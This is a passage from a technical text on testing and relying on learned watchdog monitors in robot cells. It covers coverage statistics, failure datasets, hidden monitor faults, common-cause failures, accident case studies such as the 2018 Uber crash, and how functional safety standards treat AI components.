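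Coverage is expected to fall if the controller learns to avoid the easy dangers first, because a larger share of the remaining dangers is then difficult. That shift alone cannot increase the number of crashes. For the total to rise, the stage 5 controller must have caused more crashes that the monitor could not prevent than the stage 2 controller did.

Terrosi and colleagues claim only to prove that the effect exists, not to show how common it is. Their car was immature, and even at its best it crashed about every 3.4 km without the monitor and every 8 km with it. They followed a single training process, treated all crashes alike and built the simulation so that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one. They give no margins of error, and with at most 600 drives per setting, the small rise from 0.120 to 0.125 could easily be chance. The fall in coverage, however, appeared in all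 four settings. The monitor reduced crashes at every stage, and the complete car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1, so the results are not a reason to avoid training or monitors. They do mean that engineers have to test the policy and monitor together whenever the policy changes.

In the closest published parallel for a robot arm, coverage also fell, but total misses did not rise. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, simulated an arm placing a cube in a tray. A vision-language model judged from a picture whether the arm had succeeded. A common failure was a "hover", in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. The team compared an untrained controller with one trained on its own successful attempts, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Success was determined by the simulator, not the vision-language model.

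| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers that the model accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts ending in an undetected hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The camera was low and at the front, so the rim of the tray could hide the gap beneath a cube held just below rim height. In a separate test, the model accepted none of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it. Training removed most of the high hovers and left a larger proportion of low ones.

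Refitting the controller to all its attempts, successful or not, also raised the share of accepted hovers to 41%, so part of the effect came from the fitting method rather than from learning to succeed. The controller was a script with a few adjustable numbers, and Guan and colleagues warn that a neural policy may behave differently. They showed the effect for only one task, one camera position and one model, and the controller's failures endangered nobody.

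Changes to the primary safety system can shift coverage in the same way. Suppose the scanner in the example cell misses 100 critical situations, 80 with a worker leaning over the rack and 20 with a worker hidden by steam. The monitor detects 76 of the 80 and 4 of the 20, so its coverage is 80%. The engineers then put up a panel that stops people from leaning over the rack. Only the 20 situations with steam remain, so coverage drops to 20%, even though the number of people hurt falls from 20 to 16. A manager who saw only the coverage would wrongly think the cell had become more dangerous.

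### The number of situations a test needs

Suppose a monitor misses a share $p$ of critical situations. The chance that it detects $n$ independent situations in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The engineers can rule out any $p$ for which a clean record would be very unlikely, and the usual limit for "very unlikely" is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the monitor detects 100 situations without a miss, the engineers can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 3% of such situations. The table gives the number of situations needed for different claims.

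| Claim, with 95% confidence | Situations needed with no miss | Situations needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses under 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Misses under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Misses under 1% | 299 | 473 |

All of these have to be situations that the scanner missed. If the scanner misses one approach in 1,000 and the engineers record whatever happens, they need about 300,000 dangerous approaches to collect 300 useful ones. If a worker leans towards the moving gripper once in 20 shifts, collecting 299 cases would take nearly 6,000 shifts, or five and a half years of work around the clock. The policy would probably change many times in that time, and each change could alter the coverage.

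The situations also have to be independent, and consecutive images of one worker are not. Ten repetitions by the same worker in the same overalls count as little more than one, because a monitor that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest.

An overall miss rate can hide a higher rate in one type of situation. If 250 of the 299 situations involve the rack and 49 involve a person behind a pillar, a test with no misses supports a miss rate under about 1.2% for the rack but only under 6% for the pillar. To claim under 1% for both, the engineers need 299 situations of each type with no misses.

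Tests on real robots are usually much smaller. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reports that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real runs, too few to distinguish them reliably. Even if a monitor detected all 25 dangerous situations in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 11%.

### Obtaining situations that the scanner missed

Simulation is the cheapest source of test cases. A virtual worker like the one that searched for gaps in simulated workplaces can produce hundreds of cases overnight, and engineers can run each one with and without the monitor, as Terrosi and colleagues did. But a simulation contains only what its builders put in, so if nobody modelled steam, the test cannot show that steam blinds the camera. Simulated people may also be easier to recognise than a real worker in a dirty jacket.

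In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately disrupt part of the system, for example by freezing the camera image, adding glare or delaying the stop command. This can create conditions that might otherwise take years to occur. However, the engineers choose which faults to inject and how often, so the share of faults the monitor detects in these tests may differ greatly from the share it detects in service. Fault injection also focuses on component faults rather than insufficient specifications.

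Staged tests use the real camera, the real arm and a dummy. At two minutes each, 299 tests take about ten hours, so engineers could repeat them after each major change to the policy. The tests also measure the whole response, from light reaching the camera to the arm stopping. But a dummy can't reproduce the way people hurry, change their minds or drop things, and engineers can't stage a danger they haven't foreseen.

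In *silent running*, the monitor watches a live cell and records its alarms, but its switch isn't connected to the stop line. Liu and colleagues tested the ReAP monitor on a real robot this way. Silent running is the best way to measure false stops because the people, lighting and parts are real. The 3/n rule applies here too, with n counting shifts instead of situations. After 30 shifts without a false alarm, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one shift in ten will have one.

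Silent running is much less useful for measuring missed detections. Checking every alarm is quick, but finding the dangers that the monitor missed means reviewing all the remaining video. A second sensor can reduce this work. Suppose a radar finds 30 dangerous situations that the scanner missed, and the camera monitor raised an alarm in time for 24 of them. That suggests a coverage of 80%, if those 30 situations are typical. The calculation leaves out any worker whom both the radar and the camera missed, so the true coverage may well be lower.

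Most workers will pull their hand away in time, so the engineers have to calculate from the recorded positions whether the arm would have hit the hand if the worker had not moved. A silent monitor does not protect anyone, so the cell must already be acceptably safe without it.

When a connected monitor stops the arm 0.3 m from a hand, engineers cannot observe whether the arm would have hit the hand. Terrosi and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying each drive, but workers do not repeat their movements exactly.

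### What failure datasets measure

Published recordings of robot failures could save engineers some of this effort. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), such recordings are scarce because most datasets consist of successful demonstrations and developers often discard failed runs. The collections released in 2025 and 2026 are growing, but they mainly test whether a model can recognise a failed task.

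*FailBench* combines 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, labelled only as successes or failures. About three-quarters of the failures were unintentional. In the rest, someone made a mistake on purpose or altered the recording afterwards. A detector may score well on altered recordings by recognising traces of the alteration. The best of 13 models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on contact between parts. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success, whereas a safety device should lean towards reporting failure. They also judged attempts after completion, when a protective stop would be too late.

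*RoboVAD* (Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu, 2026) provides the timing that *FailBench* lacks by marking the start and end of 1,570 faults in 5.75 hours of video. The faults include failed grips, dropped objects and collisions. Detectors were scored on how well they ranked faulty images above normal ones, and guessing would score 50%. When both the task and the type of fault were new, every method scored below 70%. That combination is the most relevant test for a watchdog monitor, which is supposed to catch dangers nobody anticipated. But the collisions are between a small tabletop arm or its load and other objects or the surroundings. The paper also lists an older collection with 433 failures in handovers between robots and people, but a failed handover need not endanger anyone.

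Much of the data also comes from robots that people were steering. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) has 5,202 runs, including 4,545 failures, but people operated the robot in 4,995 of the 5,202 runs. At most 207 failures therefore come from a learned policy, and human operators' mistakes may differ from a policy's. *Guardian* (2025) includes a set of real runs by a learned policy, but it keeps only the first and last images of each step, so it cannot be used to measure how early a monitor would have reacted.

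Developers may also leave out tasks that their method cannot handle. *Robot-WATCHDOG* used four of the ten tasks in a dataset called BotFails and excluded those with liquids or soft objects. That is reasonable for testing the method, but the score does not measure how well the monitor would work with soft objects such as the cable in a motor factory.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, list the shortage of safety benchmarks for robot manipulation among the field's main gaps and warn against treating task success as direct evidence of safety. To measure a watchdog monitor's coverage, a dataset would have to record where people were, whether the scanner had already commanded a stop, and the last moment when another stop could have prevented harm. Engineers could then discard every situation the scanner had handled and count how many of the rest the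 monitor detected in time.

### Supervisors that engineers can test completely

If a monitor has a limited number of states and rules, engineers can test all of its behaviour instead of running hundreds of random trials. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) describes how to do this for a cell in which a person and a robot share a workbench next to a spot welder.

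The supervisor tracks three risks, such as a person being near the active welder. Each risk is inactive, active or under control, so the supervisor has at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. When a sensor signal changes, rules determine how the supervisor responds, for example by switching off the welder. A program generates the supervisor's code from a mathematical model, and the tests must show that the code behaves like the model.

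The rules divide the possible sensor readings into a limited number of groups, so engineers need to test only one reading from each. For example, if a rule stops the robot whenever a person is closer than 1.0 m, readings of 0.4 m and 0.7 m have the same effect. A standard method generates sequences of inputs that would expose any difference between the code and the model. Passing all of these tests proves that the two behave identically, provided that the code has the same number of states as the model and that its conditions match the model's. The engineers check both assumptions by analysing the code. They also check the test equipment by deliberately introducing small errors into the code and confirming that the tests find every error that changes its behaviour.

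The proof covers only the supervisor's code. Gleirscher and Peleska assume the model of the cell has already been validated. If the model has no state for a person leaning over a rack, a supervisor that implements it perfectly will not respond to that person. The proof also does not show that the sensor reports a person correctly.

A learned monitor has no such groups of equivalent inputs. Its network may detect a worker in one image and miss the same worker when a shadow moves slightly. Engineers cannot tell from the network's parameters which changes will cause a miss, so they can only sample its behaviour and apply statistics such as the 3/n rule.

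The engineers can, however, keep the learned part small. In the example cell, the network could output only the positions of the hands and heads it detects. A separate rule-based program would then compare the distances, hold the stop until someone acknowledges it, and stop the arm when the network's results arrive late. The engineers could test that program completely, and they would need the 299 situations only to measure how often the network misses a person.

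## What happens when the monitor fails

Coverage describes a working monitor, but a monitor can fail when cameras freeze, computers slow down or workers change their clothes. Some of these failures are obvious within a second, while others look the same as an uneventful shift, so nobody notices that the cell has lost its second layer of protection.

### Obvious and hidden failures

The table lists the failures that matter in the example cell, with their causes and countermeasures.

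| Failure | Typical cause | Effect in the example cell | Do people notice? | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent miss | Unfamiliar posture or clothing | The gripper hits the worker's hand at full speed | Only after an injury or a near miss | More varied tests, a different kind of sensor |
| Late alarm | Overloaded computer | The arm brakes but still hits the hand | Rarely | Treat old results as lost |
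| Lost output | Crashed program, loose cable | No alarm, whatever happens | Yes, if the loss stops the arm | Heartbeat signal |
| Frozen picture | Fault in the camera software | The monitor keeps analysing an empty rack | No | Test target that changes |
| Slow drift | Dirt, different light, new workwear | Misses become more frequent over weeks | No | Tracking the scores, regular tests |
| Harmful false stop | Reflection, badly chosen rule | The arm's load swings into a bystander | Yes, but too late | A gentler response |

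A late alarm is easy to overlook because the arm still stops. Suppose the monitor's computer overheats and its reaction time grows from 0.3 s to 0.5 s. The monitor then has to detect an approaching hand when it is 2.14 m from the arm instead of 1.62 m. Engineers can detect the delay by recording when the camera took each picture and treating any result more than 0.2 s old as lost.

A change of clothing can suddenly stop a monitor from detecting a person. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the American road safety institute IIHS, warns that clothes that make people stand out to drivers may hide them from automatic braking systems. According to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi vis clothing IIHS says*, the institute drove three car models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing a track, under three levels of lighting.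 Two of the three hit the dummy in most runs. The third, a Subaru, stopped in every run but one, as Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports, and in that run the dummy wore reflective strips. One of the other two, the Mazda CX-5, slowed less on a brighter road when the dummy wore white.

The effect of high-visibility clothing varies between systems. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* describes a later test by the American motoring association, in which such clothing sometimes improved avoidance at night and sometimes caused a complete loss of detection. In the same tests, the share of night-time collisions avoided had risen from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, so a product can improve greatly on average and still fail to detect people in one kind of jacket. If a factory issued reflective jackets, its monitor's coverage could fall immediately. False stops might also become rarer, and people would probably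 mistake that for an improvement.

A false stop can itself cause harm, as the earlier examples of swinging loads and falling humanoids showed. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case from aviation. In 1997, while the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. A monitor on board was programmed to treat any roll that fast as implausible and a sign that a data connection had failed. The monitor worked as designed and reset the connection, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays during the recovery.

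An automatic response is especially risky if it moves something. NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, investigated a death in 1999 in which a worker's foot tripped a light sensor, bringing a computer-controlled platform down on his head. A monitor that makes a robot arm retreat poses a similar risk, because a false alarm makes the arm move.

### Checks that reveal a fault

Engineers can add several checks to find hidden faults before someone gets hurt, but each reveals only some of them.

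| Check | In the example cell | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat signal | The monitor sends a numbered pulse every 0.05 s | Crashed program, dead computer, broken cable | Frozen picture |
| Test target | A lamp in the camera's view blinks in a known pattern | Frozen picture, covered or displaced camera | Dirt on another part of the lens |
| Image-quality check | A program measures brightness, contrast and sharpness | Darkness, glare, dirty lens | A sharp picture that the network misreads |
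| Comparison of sensors | The camera has to detect everyone who enters the scanner's zone | Drift, missed people who walk in upright | People whom both sensors miss |
| Proof test | Someone moves a dummy hand over the rack while the arm runs | Any fault between the lens and the brakes that affects the test | Dangers unlike the test, later faults |

If a separate program on the same computer sends the *heartbeat* pulses, they continue after the detection program has crashed. So the detection program should send each pulse itself, and only after it has finished processing a new picture. The pulses would still continue if the camera kept delivering the same old picture with new numbers, but the blinking lamp reveals this fault. If the lamp switches on or off every 0.1 s but looks unchanged for 0.2 s, the picture has frozen, and the arm has moved 0.2 m in that time.

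Comparing the camera with the scanner costs almost nothing because the scanner is already there. If people enter the scanner's zone four times an hour, an eight-hour shift provides 32 tests of the camera. Suppose the monitor normally gives these people an average score of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and raises an alarm at 0.45 or above. It misses about 7% of them. If new jackets lower the average to 0.5, it misses about 31%. The average of 32 scores normally varies by only about 0.02, so a fall of 0.1 is clear after one shift. But these tests include only people whom the scanner detects, so they could fail to show that the monitor is getting worse at recognising an arm over the rack.

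A *proof test* is a complete trial of the safety function at regular intervals. It limits how long a hidden fault can last. If faults occur at a rate $\lambda$ and tests are a time $T$ apart, a fault begins on average halfway between two tests, so the monitor is out of service for a share of the time of about

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

With one disabling fault a year and a test every month, the monitor would have an undetected fault about 4% of the time, which would reduce a coverage of 80% to an effective 77%. With a test every day, the share of time falls to about 0.1%. The test dummy should wear whatever the workers currently wear, or the test will not reveal a problem with new jackets.

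None of these checks reveals a confident wrong answer. Suppose the worker's grey sleeve looks to the network like part of the grey rack. The picture is fresh and sharp, the lamp blinks, every pulse arrives on time, and the monitor reports a danger score of 0.05. It would report the same score for an empty rack. To find the error, a check would have to know that a person is there, which means detecting people better than the monitor does. The monitor's own confidence is no help either, since it comes from the same network that mistook the sleeve for the rack. Only separate information can expose the miss, such as a radar reading or a worker's report of a near miss. (Whether the law treats this as a malfunction is a separate question.)

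### Why a lost signal should stop or slow the robot

If a monitor sends a message only when it detects danger, the absence of a message can mean either that the cell is safe or that the cable is unplugged. The monitor should therefore continuously send a signal that allows the arm to move, and the switch in the stop line should open when the signal ends. If the switch opens after 0.1 s without a signal, a monitor failure stops the arm almost as quickly as an alarm would.

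A shorter limit on how long the arm can run without the monitor's signal causes more false stops. If a poor connection drops out for 0.2 s ten times a shift, a 0.1 s limit stops the arm ten times and gives workers another reason to bypass the monitor. Engineers can instead slow the arm after 0.1 s without a signal and stop it after 0.5 s, so that short dropouts delay work very little. Repairing the connection is better still, because even a short dropout leaves the cell without its monitor.

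If the risk assessment found the cell acceptable with the scanner alone, it is reasonable for the arm to keep working slowly until a technician arrives. If the assessment relied on the monitor, the arm has to stop. Running slowly gives the worker more time to notice the arm. At 0.25 m/s, a gripper 0.8 m from the worker's hand takes 3.2 s to reach it, compared with 0.8 s at 1 m/s.

A failed component can cause serious trouble when the system still treats it as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 2005 flight over Europe in which two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel while other tanks still held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults. The one ranked as healthier calculated the right commands but could not send them to the pumps.

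The aircraft also had a separate monitor for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. The investigators recommended that the low-fuel alarm always get through. In a robot cell, the equivalent mistake would be to accept the camera's alarm only when the scanner reports a fault, even though the camera is there for the times when the scanner reports no fault.

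### When both safeguards miss the same person

Suppose the scanner misses one dangerous approach a year. If the monitor misses 1% of approaches, independently of the scanner, both will miss the same one once a century on average. If the monitor misses 40% of the approaches that the scanner missed, this will happen once every two and a half years.

The same monitor can miss 1% of people overall and 40% of people in thick steam. Suppose 10,000 people a year approach the arm, 200 of them through thick steam. The monitor misses 80 of these 200 and 20 of the other 9,800, which makes 100 misses, or 1% overall. The scanner's one miss also happens in steam, so this calculation should use the monitor's 40% miss rate in steam instead of the overall 1%.

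Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula. For two protective channels A and B, the probability that both fail on the same occasion is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the channels' overall failure probabilities, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their failure probabilities in a particular kind of situation. The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for one channel also tend to be hard for the other. In the example, $p_A$ is 0.0001 and $p_B$ is 0.01, so their product is 0.000001. Adding the covariance of 0.000039 gives a 0.00004 probability that both channels fail, which is 40 times the product.

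According to Littlewood and Rushby, careful experiments showed that programs written by separate teams could not be assumed to fail independently, since some inputs are hard for everyone. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 times therefore can't be assumed to fail together only once in a million. They still think using different designs helps, but how much it helps in a particular system is hard to estimate.

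The covariance can also be negative, and designers of a watchdog monitor should aim for this. For example, an overhead camera may easily see a worker leaning over the rack, a case where the scanner fails. The two sensors then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. However, coverage can fall as the policy learns to avoid the easy dangers, so engineers cannot treat a favourable result as permanent.

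Steam makes both sensors less reliable, but a common-cause failure can also begin before anyone installs a sensor. Suppose the same engineer draws the scanner's zone and the camera's danger area from a floor plan that omits a new workbench. Both devices then ignore a person at the bench, however good the camera is. If such errors account for one in ten of the scanner's misses, and the monitor misses only 1% of the rest, both fail

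$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$$

times a year. That is eleven times the rate for independent failures, and a better network would hardly reduce it.

Separate sensors, which Terrosi and colleagues describe as good practice, do not protect against errors in a floor plan that the robot and its monitor share. One remedy is to have a second engineer measure the actual cell.

### A simple second channel that may be perfect

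Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers may multiply two probabilities after all. Their idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. It was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so someone might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

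They call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect here means that it will never fail because of its design, however long it operates. Instead of asking how often channel B fails, the engineers ask how likely it is that B has any dangerous design fault. They also make the pessimistic assumption that if B has one, it fails every time A does. This gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ is imperfect}).$$

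Multiplying the two probabilities is valid because whether A fails depends on the occasion, for example on whether there is steam, while B either always contains a fault or never does. Steam might trigger a fault in B but cannot create one, so a failure of A on a steamy day does not change the probability that B contains a fault.

This is true if the probabilities are known, but in practice, assessors have to estimate them. If A fails in a test, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels, and so lose confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability $C$ that something undermines both channels:

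$$P(\text{both fail}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B.$$

The suggested value of $C$ is 0.00001, similar to a limit that British nuclear assessors use. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the product of these values plus $C$ is about 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Improving both values to one in 10,000 would shrink their product to one in 100 million, but the total would stay near one in 100,000 because of $C$. A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, returns to this problem because an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are still not independent.

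The argument has demanding conditions:

- Either channel must be able to make the system safe on its own, with almost no equipment in common.
- The second channel must be simple enough for thorough analysis, preferably including a mathematical proof that it does what it should.
- It must never have failed in its acceptance tests. A single failure disproves the claim, and the engineers have to replace the whole channel.
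- The engineers must have described the danger correctly. A proof shows only that a device matches its description.

A learned camera monitor cannot meet these conditions, because it will already have missed some cases in testing. The scanner is simple enough, but the definition of danger it uses does not cover the worker behind the rack.

Engineers could add a light beam along the top of the rack that stops the arm whenever something interrupts the beam. Suppose the camera misses one in 100 people who lean over, the beam's design has a 1% chance of containing a fault, and $C$ is again 0.00001. Both devices would then fail together in at most about one in 9,000 such events. This leaves out worn or broken parts, which Littlewood and Rushby also ignore for simplicity. But engineers can install the beam only if they have thought of the danger at the rack, so the calculation doesn't cover unforeseen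 dangers, for which a watchdog monitor is particularly valuable.

A system also needs protection against false alarms from a simple monitor. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect is good enough to substantially reduce missed failures. If a false alarm has serious consequences, as on Flight 903, they would want that chance to be closer to one in a million, or strong test evidence that false alarms are rare.

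### Who checks the monitor

The equipment that performs each check can also fail. If a second neural network checked the first, it would add its own misses and false stops, and engineers would need something to check it too. The chain of checks has to end somewhere, ideally at a component that engineers can verify completely.

In the example cell, a small program checks the lamp, the image quality and the age of each result. If all three are in order, it passes the heartbeat to a watchdog timer, which opens the switch unless the heartbeat's next number arrives within 0.1 s. The timer has so few states that engineers can test them all, as Gleirscher and Peleska did with their supervisor.

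The last component, the switch, can fail too, for example if its contacts weld together. Putting two switches in series mostly solves this problem, because if one welds shut, the other can still stop the arm. Before each shift, the safety controller opens them one at a time and checks that each cuts the circuit. If either doesn't, the controller prevents a restart until someone has repaired the fault.

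Neither the timer nor the switches can check whether the network's answer was right, so the people responsible for the cell have to keep testing the network with dummies and investigating near misses.

### Relying on the monitor too much

A monitor can make a cell more dangerous if people relax the original protection because of it. Suppose the scanner misses one approach a year, and the monitor misses 40% of the approaches that the scanner misses. Adding the monitor then reduces unprotected approaches from 1 to 0.4 a year. If the designers later shrink the scanner's zone to save floor space, the scanner might miss three approaches a year. Even if the monitor still misses only 40% of those, 1.2 a year are unprotected, which is more than before the monitor was added. The cell is safer than it was originally only if the scanner misses fewer than 2.5 approaches a year. Designers who wrongly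 assumed independent failures and a 1% miss rate for the monitor would put that limit at 100.

The best-documented case of such reliance is a crash during road testing. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

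| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The system recognised that a collision was imminent and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | The system sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently |
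| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

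Uber introduced the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 m in that second. After the suppression ended, the system would brake at the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow gently and alert the operator. A late response can be useful even if it counts as a missed detection, since a simple calculation that ignores the time brakes need to build up force suggests that braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 s before impact would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 18 mph.

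The design relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but gave her no warning when the suppression began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Until the previous autumn, a second employee had sat beside the operator to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

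The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could have served as a watchdog monitor, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. In Volvo's later simulation, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic, but in a track test by an outside research centre, the car also avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

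After the crash, Uber solved both technical problems and left Volvo's braking on. It also put a second person back in the car and removed the suppression. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25. Its earlier concern may have had some basis, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times while they were in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the fatal crash. The NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking.

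In simpler cases from factories, people treated an automatic stop as if it had made the robot safe to approach. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old in December 2024. He entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as intended. A coworker who did not know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him.

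A similar accident happened at a car-parts factory in Alabama in 2016. ISHN's *Temp worker crushed to death by robot* reports that four workers entered a robot cell to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted abruptly, crushing a 20-year-old. According to the *Decision and Order* from OSHRC, the US commission that reviews workplace safety cases, two supervisors were among those who entered. Federal rules and the company's own rules required workers to lock out the robot first, securing it against restarting.

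ISHN's *Disabled machine guarding leads to worker fatality in Florida* describes another case, in which a worker entered a wire-mesh machine to pick up a fallen bar. A light curtain should have switched the machine off, but someone had disabled it.

None of these accounts mentions a learned monitor, so they do not show how often one leads people to relax other safeguards. They do show that the monitor in the example cell should keep its switch open whenever its camera detects someone inside, so that a coworker at the control panel cannot restart the arm. The technician still has to lock off the power before going in. Otherwise, the technician's life depends on the camera recognising a person crouching behind a machine, one of the postures it is most likely to miss.

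## What standards and law require of the monitor

Before selling a robot cell, a manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk to people is acceptable. The manufacturer can *credit* the watchdog monitor, which means counting the protection it provides, or leave it uncredited if the cell would be acceptable without it. This choice determines how much evidence the safety standards require. The choice matters much less in European law, where the monitor's status depends on its purpose and on the harm its errors could cause.

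### Credited or uncredited

| | Uncredited extra | Credited monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the monitor | Already acceptable | May be too high |
| Reliability the monitor needs | None specified | A performance level or safety integrity level |
| What engineers have to show | The monitor cannot weaken the scanner's protection | The monitor detects the danger in time and rarely fails |
| If the monitor's signal is lost | The arm may keep working slowly | The arm has to stop |

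A monitor is much easier to justify if it is left out of the safety calculation. If it can only trigger a stop, and has its own switch in the stop line, it can't remove any protection the manufacturer has counted. Ding and colleagues, for example, left their humanoid's own obstacle stop out of the calculation.

However, engineers cannot rely on an uncredited monitor to deal with a danger they have already found and judged too great. Once they know that workers lean over the rack in the example cell, they have to make that danger acceptable by other means. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, a safer design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The engineers might move the rack or install a light beam along the top of it. The uncredited monitor is then left with the dangers nobody foresaw and the small risks that remain.

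If the manufacturer relies on the monitor to reduce risk, the monitor becomes part of a safety function and needs a performance level under ISO 13849 or a SIL under IEC 61508. In ISO 13849, the level depends on how the channels are arranged, how long the parts last before a dangerous failure, how many of those failures the self-tests detect, and how well the design resists common-cause failures. A camera and computer could do well on all four even if the neural network running on them misses every worker wearing grey sleeves.

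Suppose the engineers count the network's misses as dangerous failures anyway. With the earlier figures of one scanner miss in 20 shifts (160 hours) and 80% coverage, the scanner and the monitor both miss someone once in 800 hours. The lowest performance level, a, requires an average of at least 10,000 hours between dangerous failures. To meet it, the monitor could miss at most 1.6% of the situations the scanner misses, which would take almost 190 independent tests without a miss to demonstrate. Level d would take about 100 times as many tests.

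### Why learned components fit the standards badly

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, points out that the software part of IEC 61508 was written for a different way of developing software. Engineers traditionally specify what a program must do, write it and test it against the specification. A learned component instead gets its behaviour mainly from data. Nobody can fully specify what a person looks like in a camera image, so however many tests the engineers run, they have no complete specification to test the monitor against.

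More training data does not necessarily help the monitor detect rare dangers. TR 5469 warns that further training can overemphasise common cases and overlook extreme but critical ones. Suppose a factory adds 100,000 images to the monitor's training data, and only ten show someone leaning over the rack. The network's average accuracy may rise while it gets worse at detecting people in that position, whom the scanner cannot detect.

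Errors are also hard to repair. IEC 61508 calls a failure *systematic* if it has a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing or procedures can remove. Missing the grey sleeve is such a failure, because the network will miss the same image every time. In an ordinary program, an engineer could correct the faulty rule and test whatever depends on it. Retraining the network to recognise grey sleeves changes parameters that it also uses for other images, so the engineers have to repeat the other tests too. If the monitor keeps learning in the factory, it gradually becomes different from the version they tested.

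ISO/IEC note that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on insufficient specifications, is an exception and discusses machine learning in an annex.

### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

TR 5469 proposes sorting the AI in a machine into six usage levels. The last column of the table shows how these levels apply to the example cell.

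| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, can make decisions automatically | A credited camera monitor that stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, cannot make decisions automatically | A network that tells a technician when the scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A learning program that helps design the controller's stopping rule |
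| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make decisions automatically | A learning program that helps design the dirty-window warning |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An uncredited camera monitor |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on an isolated computer that counts finished parts |

Level C in TR 5469 explicitly includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. An uncredited watchdog monitor fits this description almost exactly. TR 5469 also gives the example of AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The learned policy affects how often the arm moves towards people, so it probably belongs in level C as well.

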